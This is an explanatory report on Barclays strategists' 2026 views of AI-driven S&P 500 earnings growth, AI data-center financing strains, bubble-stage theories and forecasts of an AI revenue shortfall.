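# Barclays's October 2026 survey on AI-dependent profits and investor complacency

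## What Barclays said in October 2026

On October 28, 2026, Alex Altmann, global head of equities tactical strategies at the British bank Barclays, said on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* that artificial intelligence would supply about 75% of the growth in S&P 500 profits in 2027. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies, weighted by market value. Altmann also said that investors were in a "denial phase" about strains in the financing of the AI build-out, the construction of data centers full of specialized chips. He cited a Barclays survey in which 60% of investors saw that financing as a problem.

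The profit forecast assumes that companies will keep increasing their purchases of AI equipment. The survey question was about funding for those purchases. If lenders and shareholders stop providing it, the orders will stop and much of the forecast growth won't happen.

Nearly everything public about the two figures comes from one article, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026). It reported them the day after the recording and added that about two-thirds of the growth would come from semiconductors. Luis Rijo runs PPC Land, a news site that covers online advertising. Its readers have a stake because Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of their AI buildout with advertising income.

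### From a chip order to the index

The largest buyers of AI equipment are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Amazon, which pay for much of their building from their own cash flow. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. According to the companies' disclosures, the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $226 billion in 2024, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. Neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power, buy the same equipment on a smaller scale, and most of them carry heavy debts.

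Accounting rules let a chip order raise the seller's profit immediately while spreading the buyer's cost over several years. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to produce. Ignoring tax, the chip maker books $6 billion of profit that year. The cloud company records the chips as an asset and charges their cost against profit over their working life, say $2 billion a year for five years. If both companies are in the index, the order raises the index's total profit by $4 billion in the first year, before any customer has paid for anything the chips do. In the second year, the cloud company charges another $2 billion, but the chip maker earns another $6 billion only if somebody places another such order. Profits can keep growing this way only if orders keep growing.

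The cloud companies expect to earn the money back by renting out the computing power, so their profits can rise too. By the summer, according to The Jakarta Post's *Data center reality check could slam brakes on AI earnings boom* (2026), market analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by more than 27% over the following 12 months, driven largely by the cloud companies and by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

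Investors track this through earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. For the index, EPS is its companies' combined profit, expressed on the index's own scale. In a strategy report of November 19, Barclays forecast index EPS of $377 for 2026 and $434 for 2027, a rise of $57, or 15%. The Chinese financial portal Jinrongjie (金融界) summarized the report in *巴克莱：AI增长故事未终结，2027年标普500盈利仍有望增15%* (2026). Barclays attributed 73% of the index's expected growth to semiconductors, hardware and capital goods (mostly machinery and electrical equipment). If that share holds for 2027, the three sectors would supply about $42 of the $57.

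Altmann's 75% is a contribution to earnings growth, meaning the part of the index's yearly rise in profit that comes from one group of companies. This can be much larger than the group's share of total profit. If the index's profit rises from $377 to $434, and an imaginary group's part of it rises from $80 to $122, the group supplies nearly three-quarters of the growth but earns only 28% of the profit. The 75% is not a forecast that AI will earn three-quarters of large American companies' profit.

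The forward earnings multiple is a share price divided by the profit per share expected over the next year. In September 2026 Barclays raised its year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,800 to 7,950 after an earnings season led by technology companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Barclays lifts S&P 500 index's year-end target to 7,950 on strong earnings* (2026). At 7,950, with $434 of profit expected, the index would stand at about 18 times forward earnings. Bad news about AI orders can lower the index in two ways, since analysts may cut the $434 forecast and investors may also pay less than 18 times the reduced figure.

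AI financing is the debt and equity that companies raise to pay for AI data centers, chips and power. Hyperscalers used to need little of it. On a Barclays podcast, one of the bank's credit specialists described companies worth more than a trillion dollars, nearly all of it in their shares, with no meaningful net debt. These companies were starting to issue bonds to fund their building instead of relying on cash flow alone. The specialist thought a little borrowing was responsible, but pointed out that for companies of this size a little can mean very large dollar amounts. The description of another Barclays episode, *AI credit supply tests market capacity*, put the AI ecosystem at roughly 20% of all US corporate bond issuance for the year to date. The bank's investment banking site, in a notice for an episode on whether credit markets can keep financing the boom, mentions more than $500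 billion in total hyperscaler, data-center and chip-financing debt. Hyperscalers turned to borrowing because the build-out, as Continuum Economics observed in *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?*, was rapidly using up their free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for its operations and capex.

Lenders who doubt a borrower demand a wider credit spread, the extra yield the borrower pays over government bonds. By December 1, 2026, the spread on neoclouds' high-yield (lower-rated) bonds had risen from under 400 basis points (4 percentage points) to 530, according to Barclays research that Jinrongjie (金融界) summarized in *AI交易急转！巴克莱：2026年至今已融资4620亿美元* (2026). On $1 billion of new debt, a spread of 530 basis points adds $53 million a year to the interest the US government would pay. The earlier spread would have added less than $40 million.

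"Denial phase" is Altmann's label, taken from a popular chart of the life of a bubble. In the chart, denial is the first decline after the peak, when investors still expect the rise to resume. Altmann declined, however, to say that the AI bubble had burst. Complacency here means holding more of a risk, or accepting a lower return for it, than one's own information justifies. A correction is a fall of at least 10% in an index from its recent high, which the S&P 500 went through in November.

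### The recording

Bloomberg posted the episode on its podcast channel on YouTube under the title "What Wall Street Really Thinks About the AI Trade Now". It runs for nearly 40 minutes. The page carries the date October 29, but one of the hosts gives the recording date on air as October 28. The hosts, Tracy Alloway and Joe Weisenthal, asked Altmann about historical precedents for AI capex, about whether AI is really immune to interest rates, and about what the episode's description calls "the KOSPI-fication of the S&P 500". (The KOSPI is South Korea's main share index, in which a couple of chip makers carry a very large weight.)

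Anyone can check the spoken words, but a clean written version does not seem to exist. Rijo warns that YouTube's automatic transcript garbles several company names and figures. He also cautions that the episode contained no new disclosures, and that most of its numbers were either Altmann's own estimates or Barclays research, offered in conversation. The two sound alike in conversation, but the difference affects how far a number can be relied on. Clients can question the model behind a research forecast, while a strategist's estimate may be a rounding of that forecast or a figure worked out that morning.

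The 75% can be partly checked against Barclays's written research report of November 19, three weeks later, which gives a figure of 73%. The report counts whole sectors, including parts that have little to do with AI, so it does not measure the same thing. But the two figures are close, so Altmann's is unlikely to be a slip of the tongue or a transcription error. There is no comparable check for the 60%.

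The conversation also took place in an unusually busy week. On October 26 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed a registration statement for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The filing gave outsiders a detailed look at the finances of a leading AI laboratory. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, Lorica (2026) discussed it with the investor Evangelos Simoudis, and they contrasted explosive revenue growth and improving economics with mounting commitments to pay for computing power. On the afternoon of the 28th the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced its decision on interest rates, which affect the cost of data-center loans. While the Fed's chair was still speaking, the software and cloud company Oracle published long-term guidance from its investor day. Alphabet and Microsoft then published their quarterly results during the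 recording, and their shares moved in opposite directions. The hosts turned to those results at about the 32nd minute, so most of what Altmann said came before the results were out, and whatever he said about them was a first reaction.

### The survey behind the 60%

Much less is on record about the survey. Barclays does not appear to have published it, and no public source seems to give its date, the number and kind of investors who answered, the wording of the question or the answer options. Rijo gives just the gist, that 60% of the investors surveyed see AI financing as a problem. His article puts "only" before the number, which is an interpretation. Whether the facts support it is a separate question from what the survey measured.

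Each of the missing details could change what the figure means, and the date is perhaps the most important. Neocloud shares and bonds began to sell off in late September 2026, and by December 1 the companies had lost 51% of their market value, according to the Barclays research that Jinrongjie summarized. An investor who called financing a problem in August was making a prediction, but by late October that answer was closer to a description of the news, and it would be more surprising that 40% answered differently.

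The wording matters nearly as much, because "Is AI financing a problem?" could refer to neoclouds that already struggle to borrow, to the hyperscalers, or to the whole market. It could also mean a problem today or one that may arrive in 2028. A credit investor who expects a few small companies to default and an equity investor who worries about Microsoft's balance sheet might give the same answer.

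The meaning of the 60% figure depends on which answers investors could choose. If they chose between yes and no, up to 40% saw no problem. If they could also answer "don't know", that share is smaller. If they picked their main worries from a list that included inflation, war and interest rates, 60% would be very high, and those who didn't pick financing might still have been worried about it.

A bank usually surveys its own clients, and its client list can lean toward hedge funds, which trade quickly and often with borrowed money, or toward pension funds and insurers, which mostly do neither. With 100 respondents drawn at random, a result of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With 400 respondents, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Clients who choose to answer a bank's questionnaire are not a random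 sample, and the margin of error doesn't include the error this adds.

Hedgeweek's report on a different Barclays survey, about how institutional investors use AI in credit trading, breaks down the results by type of investor. Nearly three-quarters of the hedge funds that responded said they used AI daily. The same breakdown for the financing question would show whether the doubters are the people who lend to AI companies or the people who own their shares. Without it, the 60% supports only the claim that a majority of the investors Barclays asked, probably at some point in 2026, had misgivings of some kind about how companies were paying for AI.

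### Barclays's interests

Barclays stands to earn money from the boom Altmann was describing. It is one of 22 underwriters of Anthropic's share sale, which Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley lead. Underwriters collect a fee for finding buyers for new shares, usually by buying the shares from the company and reselling them to investors. Weisenthal raised the connection during the episode and said the hosts would not ask Altmann about Anthropic. He first described Barclays as "managing" the offering, then settled on "involved in this", which was accurate. According to Rijo, everything listeners heard about Anthropic came from the hosts, not Altmann.

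An underwriter of an AI company has a reason to want investors to be optimistic about AI. Altmann's remark about denial goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. It is harder to tell whether the 75% figure serves that interest, since a bull can cite it as proof that the boom is producing real profits and a bear as proof that the market has a single point of failure. The arrangement more clearly limited the conversation about AI financing, because the guest from Barclays had to leave out Anthropic, one of the biggest customers for computing power. Anthropic had just revealed very large commitments to buy computing power, and its ability to pay directly affects whether the companies that build data centers can repay their lenders.

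Altmann's position inside the bank creates a different incentive. In announcing his appointment, Barclays (2024) said the newly created role would "drive and monetise actionable market content" for clients. He reports to Ronnie Wexler, the global head of equities distribution, the side of the business that deals with investors. He came from the hedge fund firm Millennium, where he managed a portfolio, after ten years as head of equity trading strategy at Citigroup and earlier jobs at Royal Bank of Scotland and JPMorgan. A strategist in such a post is valuable to the bank when clients find the ideas useful enough to trade on, which rewards timely, striking claims, whether optimistic or gloomy.

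Altmann does not seem to be habitually pessimistic. According to episode descriptions for Barclays's weekly podcast, he presented a bullish view of US shares earlier in 2026, during the market shock that followed the Iran war. In an episode around the middle of the year, he explained why the near-term outlook had become more stretched even though the fundamentals remained supportive. The October warning continued that shift.

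The same descriptions place Altmann in the Markets division, and the bank lists Global Markets and Research as separate businesses. Markets executes trades for institutional investors and supplies them with ideas. Research publishes forecasts under the names of its analysts, among them Venu Krishna, who wrote the December 1 report on the AI sell-off, and Ajay Rajadhyaksha, the global chairman of research. Newspapers tend to write "Barclays says" when citing either one. On November 19, three weeks after Altmann spoke of denial, Barclays was targeting 8,700 for the S&P 500 in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026). In September, it had set a target of 7,950 for the end of 2026.

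## Denial or correction: two readings from the same bank

Altmann's argument began with his impression of his clients. When the *Odd Lots* hosts asked whether investors had a consensus view of AI, he said that they did and that it was bullish. According to Rijo's transcript of the exchange, he said investors in the US, Europe and Asia would give an overwhelmingly positive answer if forced to choose with a "gun to their head". He summarised his clients' view as "We're not stopping this train", and the strength of their agreement worried him.

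After discussing the mood of clients, Altmann turned to credit. Neoclouds, the most indebted builders in the boom, were already finding it hard to borrow. Altmann thought their trouble was an early warning for the rest of the build-out, and that many investors were ignoring it because they were so excited about AI. He acknowledged that other commentators had said the bubble had burst, but he stopped short of saying so himself.

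Problems at weak companies can be an early sign of wider trouble because these companies need lenders sooner. A neocloud has to raise new money for its next batch of chips, whereas Microsoft can pay for much of its own from last quarter's sales. How much we can learn about Microsoft from a neocloud's difficulties depends on why lenders pulled back. If they think one company has borrowed too much, the problem can end with that company. But if they have lowered their estimate of what any data center will earn, that also applies to the ones Alphabet and Oracle are building, and the stronger companies only have more time. Altmann's warning holds only if lenders now doubt data centers in general.

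The claim about investors' mood is the weakest part of the case. A forced choice between bullish and bearish doesn't measure conviction, so an investor who puts the odds at 55 to 45 gives the same answer as one with no doubts. Barclays' *Hyperscalers* (2025), a podcast episode of November 11, 2025, also provides contrary evidence. The host, Ronnie Wexler, had just returned from a week of investor meetings in Asia. He said that for the first time concern had taken up more of the discussion than optimism, and that most of it was about whether the hyperscalers could sustain their capex. That was almost a year before Altmann described a near-unanimous bullish consensus. Chip shares still rose to a peak in June 2026, so the worried investors either changed their minds or kept their shares despite their concerns.

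The market was already unsettled in October. Khanna (2026) wrote in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, published on the morning of the 28th, hours before the recording, that investors had been asking hard questions for a month. Shares in the hyperscalers had fallen, and the selling had spread to their suppliers. The falling prices don't refute Altmann, since denial on the bubble chart requires a decline, but they do count against the idea that nobody had noticed the risks.

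The optimism he described outlasted a much larger fall. On November 21, with the S&P 500 in a correction, Ma (2026) found in *Stock market correction?* that Wall Street was still bullish on 2027. One chief investment officer expected the index to rise 45% to 10,000.

### The chart behind the word

Writers usually credit the bubble chart to Jean-Paul Rodrigue, a transport geographer who taught for many years at Hofstra University in New York. The chart shows price over time as a single curve. *Stages in a Bubble*, the web page that presents it, divides the life of a bubble into four phases. The page also puts the chart in the public domain, which probably helped it spread.

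In the stealth phase, well-informed investors buy quietly. In the awareness phase, others notice the rising price and join them, though early buyers may cause short sell-offs by taking profits. In the mania phase, the public buys in large numbers, often with borrowed money, while the well-informed and many institutions sell their holdings. The blow-off begins when an event makes nearly everyone realize at about the same time that the situation has changed, and prices then fall faster than they rose.

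Rodrigue places denial in the blow-off phase, when "many try to reassure the public that this is just a temporary setback". Some people believe the reassurance, but not for long. The curve later reaches a stage marked "return to normal", followed by fear, capitulation and despair.

Altmann's use of "denial" fits Rodrigue's chart only loosely. On the chart, a market in denial has already passed its peak, which is very close to the claim Altmann declined to make. His two statements are compatible if he meant a mood rather than a position on the curve. He was also talking about denial among institutions, whereas in Rodrigue's scheme the institutions leave during the mania and the public holds the losses. Finally, Rodrigue puts the bankruptcies of heavily indebted owners late, after prices have collapsed, while Altmann wants the indebted companies to come first.

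An older account of manias, usually traced to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, fits Altmann's reading better. As *Market Bubbles and Crashes* summarises it, people who have borrowed heavily become overstretched when markets stop rising. This "distress" produces unexpected failures, followed by revulsion and panic. The paper criticises such accounts for leaving a lot unexplained, including how far real improvements in business drove the boom and what set off the speculation.

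A larger problem with every version of the story is that nobody can confirm the label while it would still be useful. Rodrigue's awareness phase may contain several sell-offs, each starting from a higher level than the last. In each one, investors see prices fall and hear people call the fall temporary, just as they do in the blow-off. The reassurance turns out to be wrong only in the blow-off, and investors can't tell which phase they were in until prices reach a new high or go a long time without one.

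Professionals had the same trouble. On 8 November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies thought the AI investment cycle might have peaked or might be entering a mid-cycle correction, according to the Times of Oman's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026). Some bulls used the investor George Soros's account of booms to argue that the fall was good news. Soros described booms in which the underlying belief grows stronger each time it survives an outside shock, so the bulls saw a steep fall as a chance to buy before prices accelerated. Rastogi (2026), in *Dead Load*, thought they were reading Soros backwards. One reason to agree is that Soros was writing about external shocks, while a shortage of money for data centers comes from the build-out itself.

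The chart has a poor record as a forecasting tool. MarketWatch's *Why a 'return to normal' could mean disaster for the stock market* reports that the fund manager John Hussman used it to warn investors in the spring of 2020. He placed the market at "return to normal", with fear, capitulation and despair still to come, and compared the moment with May 2001, December 2007 and May 2008. The S&P 500 set a new record that August. Rodrigue has been more careful. At the eighth anniversary of the bull market that began in 2009, Business Insider asked him where the market stood on his chart. ExpertFile reproduces his reply that he had long ago given up making precise assessments of bubbles.

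In *The stages of bubbles*, the blogger mrzepczynski (2023) calls the model a narrative that doesn't explain causes or make predictions. That is slightly unfair to Rodrigue, who does blame central banks for supplying too much credit. But the curve has no dates or amounts, so an analyst can fit almost any decline to it.

### What followed earlier run-ups

Counting past booms gives a better idea of the odds. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests Eugene Fama's claim that shares which have risen sharply do not, on average, go on to earn unusually low returns. Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts that stock prices have bubbles, which he defines as irrational, strong price increases that imply a predictable strong decline.

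The three economists searched American data from 1928 onward for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years. By that definition, 21 of the industries crashed and 19 did not.

Two years after the run-up, the industries that crashed had lost 42% on average, and the others had gained 46%. An investor who bought all of them would have roughly broken even, and so would one who held the whole market over the same periods. Fama was right about the average, but the chance of a crash grew with the size of the run-up. It was 20% for an industry that had beaten the market by 50 points, 53% at 100 points, and 80% at 150.

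These results make "denial" a less obvious explanation. Investors who stay in a booming industry may know that it could crash and still have a reason to wait. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months after the industry first met the test. Computer hardware shares met it in March 1999, more than doubled over the next 17 months, and then lost 68%. An investor who sold in March 1999 was right about the bubble but missed that gain. Waiting for proof was also expensive, because in 17 of the 21 crashes the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

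The study also shows that large dips are common. The 19 industries that avoided a crash all fell at some point in the following two years, by 20% on average and by as much as 32%. Healthcare shares, which qualified in April 1980, dropped 28% at one point. Someone using Rodrigue's chart could have called that dip denial, but the shares finished the two years 124% higher.

Chip shares had fallen further than this by November 19, 2026, when MarketWatch reported that the main index of American semiconductor companies was 34% below its June peak. That is more than in any of the 19 American cases that avoided a crash, but less than the 40% fall that the study counts as a crash. The comparison is rough, since the study used monthly returns for whole industries. The study also included 107 run-ups in other countries. Of these, 53 ended in a crash, and some of the industries that avoided one had fallen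 by more than 34%.

Greenwood and colleagues found that booms were more likely to crash when volatility had increased, when companies had issued a lot of new shares, when the price rise had accelerated, and when newer companies had outperformed older ones. The AI boom has had at least one very large share issue, Anthropic's November listing, which Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, calls the biggest initial public offering ever. But the study measured share issues, and Altmann was worried about companies that depend on loans and bonds, so it doesn't directly test his early warning.

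The percentages are also fragile because they are based on only 40 American cases. Eight of the 21 crashes come from two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s, so conditions particular to either period could explain a large part of the result.

### Rajadhyaksha's correction

Ajay Rajadhyaksha, the bank's chairman of research, gave the other reading in Barclays's 2027 outlook, published on November 19. By then, prices had fallen much further than on the day Altmann spoke. According to MarketWatch, Rajadhyaksha saw a correction, with investors moving money out of AI and into cyclical, healthcare and defense shares. He expected overbuilding to become a problem eventually, but not in 2027.

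Rajadhyaksha made the case at greater length in a *Financial Times* article, most of which the pensions blogger Tapper (2026) quoted on December 2 in *No need to cash in DC pots*. He conceded to the bears that some suppliers were financing their own customers, that chip companies would lose some business to American export restrictions, and that higher borrowing costs would make investors nervous about indebted companies. But the hyperscalers paid for the vast majority of the capex, he argued, and they had entered the boom with the strongest balance sheets in corporate history. In the dot-com years, telecom companies had borrowed to lay fiber far ahead of demand, whereas this time customers were already waiting for capacity. Microsoft's Azure cloud business had grown 48% in the latest quarter, Amazon's cloud business 39% and Google's 103%. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the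 patterns on advanced chips, expected demand to exceed its planned supply through 2028.

Construction schedules support him on timing. According to 金融界's summary, the Barclays strategy report of the same date estimated that 70% to 80% of the additional American data-center capacity due in 2027 was already under construction. Builders are unlikely to abandon projects halfway through. Rajadhyaksha even thought that some delays, which looked more likely after the Democrats' midterm victories, might help technology companies by reducing the risk of overbuilding.

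The sales figures are weaker support than they look. In the American run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied, fast sales growth did not distinguish the industries that crashed from those that lasted, although it had some predictive value abroad. Companies in a boom usually have eager customers, but they run into trouble if those customers relied on outside funding that has since stopped.

Rajadhyaksha's most striking evidence was the price of leading semiconductor shares, which he said traded at three to four times forward earnings, "priced like distressed cyclicals". He called this mid-cycle fear. In his view, long bull markets rarely end when the leading shares have already "de-rated", meaning that investors have cut the multiple of earnings they will pay.

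A multiple that low is very unusual. Suppose a chip maker's shares cost $35 and analysts expect a profit of $10 per share, which gives 3.5 times forward earnings. If the analysts are right and the profit lasts, the company earns its full market value in three and a half years, and the shares are a great bargain. If profit drops to $2 per share, the same $35 is 17.5 times earnings, which is no bargain. Investors leave shares at 3.5 times only when many of them don't believe the forecast. For this reason, cyclical companies often look cheapest near the top of their cycle, when profits are high and about to fall.

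So the multiple is good evidence that the owners of those chip shares were not in denial by mid-November, but much weaker evidence that their fear was misplaced. It also covers a fairly narrow group of companies. The seven largest technology companies, including Nvidia, traded at 18.8 times forward earnings later that month, according to a guest on the investment program summarized in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026). That was their lowest multiple since the end of 2018, but still far above a distressed valuation.

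Rajadhyaksha's precedent was the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index tumbled. The technology boom then sped up in 1999. The episode shows that a frightening fall need not end a boom, but it is an odd source of comfort because the dot-com crash began in 2000. Rajadhyaksha would probably accept that. He wrote that AI might well have its own "Wile E Coyote moment", after the cartoon animal that runs off a cliff and drops only when it looks down. This is close to what Altmann meant by denial, and Rajadhyaksha disagrees with the bears mainly about timing.

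The comparison has weaknesses even on timing. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times in the autumn of 1998, but in November 2026, as Croucher noted, it was still raising them, with the yield on ten-year government bonds near 5%. The 1998 crisis also reached technology shares from outside, through Russian debt and a fund that had little to do with the internet, while the strain in 2026 began among the companies building the data centers.

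An admirer of Rodrigue's chart could answer that newspaper articles telling investors not to panic are to be expected in the denial phase. But a competent strategist would write the same article in an ordinary correction, so it doesn't help readers tell which one they are in. Tapper found the article's confidence compelling and decided to stay in technology shares. Rajadhyaksha did make a claim that readers will be able to check, that 2027 would "emphatically" not be the year of collapse, while Altmann named no month or price at which his warning would have failed.

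### If the AI trade unravels

Rajadhyaksha's warning in the outlook is as stark as anything Altmann said. He wrote that the economy depended on American consumers, company profits and AI capex. He said the first two still looked strong. About 84% of S&P 500 companies had beaten analysts' estimates in the third quarter, and profits were up 31% from a year earlier. He then warned that "all of that is irrelevant if the AI trade is truly unraveling."

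The argument is that a collapse of the AI trade would pull the whole stock market down, because most of the world's trillion-dollar companies depend on AI. Households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less, which economists call a negative wealth effect. Weaker spending would hurt companies outside technology. AI had also contributed more than one percentage point of America's roughly 2.7% growth in 2026, and a halt to construction would directly remove much of that.

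Some historical evidence backs the warning. In the 21 American industry crashes that Greenwood and colleagues identified, the stock market as a whole lost 13% on average over the two years after the run-up. Rajadhyaksha's supports also overlap. Barclays expects most profit growth to come from the sectors that sell AI equipment, so much of the second support, profit growth, comes from the third, AI spending.

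Even so, Barclays set its 2027 target for the S&P 500 at 8,700, in line with those of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The chief investment officer in Ma's article foresaw a 45% rise to 10,000, which implies a starting level of about 6,900. Investors were paying about 18 times Barclays's 2026 profit forecast at that level, and would be paying 20 times its 2027 forecast at 8,700. The target therefore depends both on the forecast profits arriving and on investors paying somewhat more for each dollar of profit than they did in late November.

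The bank therefore recommended holding more equities relative to bonds than a standard portfolio would, and buying selectively as AI shares fell. It preferred established hyperscalers, profitable chip companies, and companies that had shown they could make money from AI and fund its development themselves. It advised all investors to diversify beyond technology, and suggested that those who remained skeptical hedge with value, quality and healthcare shares in the US and Europe.

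MarketWatch also quoted the strategists as "more cautious" on businesses that needed uninterrupted access to outside capital, expected free cash flow only far in the future, or had data centers that still lacked power and permits. Many neoclouds fit that description. Clients who followed Altmann and those who followed Rajadhyaksha would have avoided roughly the same companies, but they would have disagreed about Microsoft.

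### Where the two readings part

One disagreement is about how much a fall in chip profits would hurt the index's profit forecast. The strategy report that 金融界 summarized named the concentration of profits as the main risk, since semiconductors, hardware and capital goods make up only 32% of the index's value but nearly three-quarters of its expected growth. In Barclays's stress test, however, a moderate cut to chip profits barely reduced the index's growth. Altmann worried that if financing fails, customers will cancel orders and a chip maker's profit could fall by far more than analysts usually cut from a forecast.

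The readings also differ on whether investors have already priced the risk, meaning that they have marked shares down enough to compensate them for bearing it. Altmann was describing the market of October 28. By November 19, chip multiples had collapsed, and the ordinary S&P 500, in which the technology giants weigh most, had lost 13% of its valuation over six months relative to a version that weights every company equally. Barclays called that the largest such drop since the pandemic. Altmann could therefore have been right about October but out of date three weeks later. The drop does not establish that the new prices were low enough, and forecasts of 10,000 suggest that some professionals still gave a crash very little weight.

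The hardest disagreement to settle is whether credit trouble spreads. Barclays's research department added a third view on December 1, when Venu Krishna reported that credit risk was driving the correction. According to 金融界's summary, the selling started with neoclouds in late September and widened after the midterm elections and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, until the whole index was in a correction. That order fits Altmann's early warning, although the election and Nvidia's troubles had causes of their own. Krishna also observed that analysts kept raising their revenue forecasts for neoclouds while the shares collapsed. He concluded that investors were worried about debt and the cost of financing, not demand. If so, Rajadhyaksha's figures on cloud growth, though impressive, don't address the sellers' concerns.

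His argument about who pays for the capex addresses their doubt and is the stronger part of his case. Rich companies can keep building when lenders refuse the poor ones. But the European Central Bank found in November, as Croucher reported, that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most of the American hyperscalers, and that they were increasingly covering the gap with debt. The hyperscalers can borrow far more cheaply than a neocloud and for much longer. Rajadhyaksha's forecast for 2027 depends on lenders continuing to make that distinction.

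## The view that AI revenue cannot pay for the spending

Altmann and Rajadhyaksha disagreed about whether data centers will keep getting funding, but neither based his argument on a lack of paying customers. Other analysts think customers will not pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the equipment, or will not do so before it is obsolete. If they are right, lenders who pull back from neoclouds have judged the business correctly, and investors who worry only about financing have overlooked the cause of the financing problem.

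### Gartner's forecast

On October 14, two weeks before Altmann's interview, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) calculated in a press release that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to justify their investment. Gartner forecast no more than $3.6 trillion of revenue in the body of the release, which Gibson (2026) reprinted in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*. It expected AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. If they spend that much, more than $4 trillion of assets could face write-downs by the end of 2032. Gartner also predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030.

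A company writes down an asset when it no longer expects the asset to earn back its cost, and the reduction comes out of that year's profit. The $4 trillion is the value exposed to this risk, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. A neocloud could also stop operating independently without going bankrupt, because a hyperscaler might buy it for its chips and power contracts.

The $8.5 trillion is the sum of the announced capital spending, the cost of financing it, and a 12% return on the capital invested, which Gartner treats as the minimum investors will accept. Spending accounts for about $7 trillion, so revenue of $3.6 trillion would fall about $3.4 trillion short even if lenders charged no interest and shareholders wanted no profit.

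The cut-off date probably matters more. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects yearly spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030. Chips installed late that year can earn almost nothing before the year ends, yet their full cost seems to count toward the $8.5 trillion. Some of the shortfall may therefore be revenue that arrives in 2031 or later, and Gartner's earliest date for reaching the 12% return is the end of 2032. But Gartner's three parts don't mention electricity, staff or repairs. If Gartner left those out, the owners need more than $8.5 trillion.

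The revenue forecast depends heavily on which companies receive the money. When a law firm buys an AI tool for drafting contracts, the seller may own no data center and pass on only part of the fee to a company that does. Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies with significant infrastructure, and Hong puts the share at no more than 30%. Hong also reports that sales of AI software, services and consumer products will reach $4.4 trillion by 2030. The figures could be consistent if that is the yearly figure for 2030, since $3.6 trillion is 30% of $12 trillion, a plausible total for several years of sales rising to that level. It can't be the total for the whole period, because 30% of it would be only $1.3 trillion. If it is the yearly figure, Gartner is forecasting enormous demand for AI, with most of the revenue going to companies that don't own the chips.

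Barclays's analysts traced part of the same money and found a larger share reaching the owners. *AI利润格局*, by 高, summarized their August 28 report on AI labs, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that develop the models. For every $100 a lab earns, it pays a cloud company $35 to $41 to run its models, and the cloud company keeps about $12 to $19 of that as operating profit. The labs also rent computing power to train new models, and with training included, Barclays put the cloud companies' AI revenue at 90% of the labs' revenue in 2026, falling to 73% in 2028. These shares don't strictly contradict Gartner's, because the labs are only part of the market. They also make the cloud companies' position look somewhat better than it is, since labs have paid for some of their training with investors' money.

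Gartner's warning about write-downs applies only if companies keep spending at the current pace, which they may be unable to do. Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that developers and local authorities had delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large data-center projects in 2026. The brokerage Bernstein thought only about 35% of the American pipeline was credible. Less building would narrow Gartner's gap, but it would also remove chip orders and, with them, much of the profit growth behind Altmann's 75%.

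The 80% figure for neoclouds is the least reliable part of the October release. It rests on a narrower forecast of spending on rented computing power built for AI. In August, Gartner (2026) expected customers to spend $42 billion on it in 2026 and $66 billion in 2027, and the October release extended the forecast to $174 billion in 2030. Will Sommer, a Gartner analyst, argued that this growth would be too slow for most providers to recover their investment before newer chips replace the current ones. But Anthropic alone has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the 12 months after its November filing, more than Gartner forecasts for the whole market in 2027. Either Gartner is leaving out many of the largest contracts or its forecast is far too low. Those contracts matter a great deal to neoclouds, since CoreWeave's customers include Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

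The broader conclusion has more support. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, discuss a comparison of several estimates, including their own, which suggest that the companies need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. That is five to six times what they earn now, and reaching it in four years would take growth of 50% to 57% a year. The consulting firm Bain puts the requirement much higher, at $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*. The estimates therefore agree less closely than the economists' title suggests, but all of them are far above current revenue.

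### Slow customers and short-lived chips

Cummings expects somebody to make trillions of dollars from AI eventually, but too late to justify the present spending. *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* (Mills, 2026) reports that Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI lab Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their operations around AI. Businesses were similarly slow to adapt to electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories were still rearranging their floors to suit electric motors in the 1920s.

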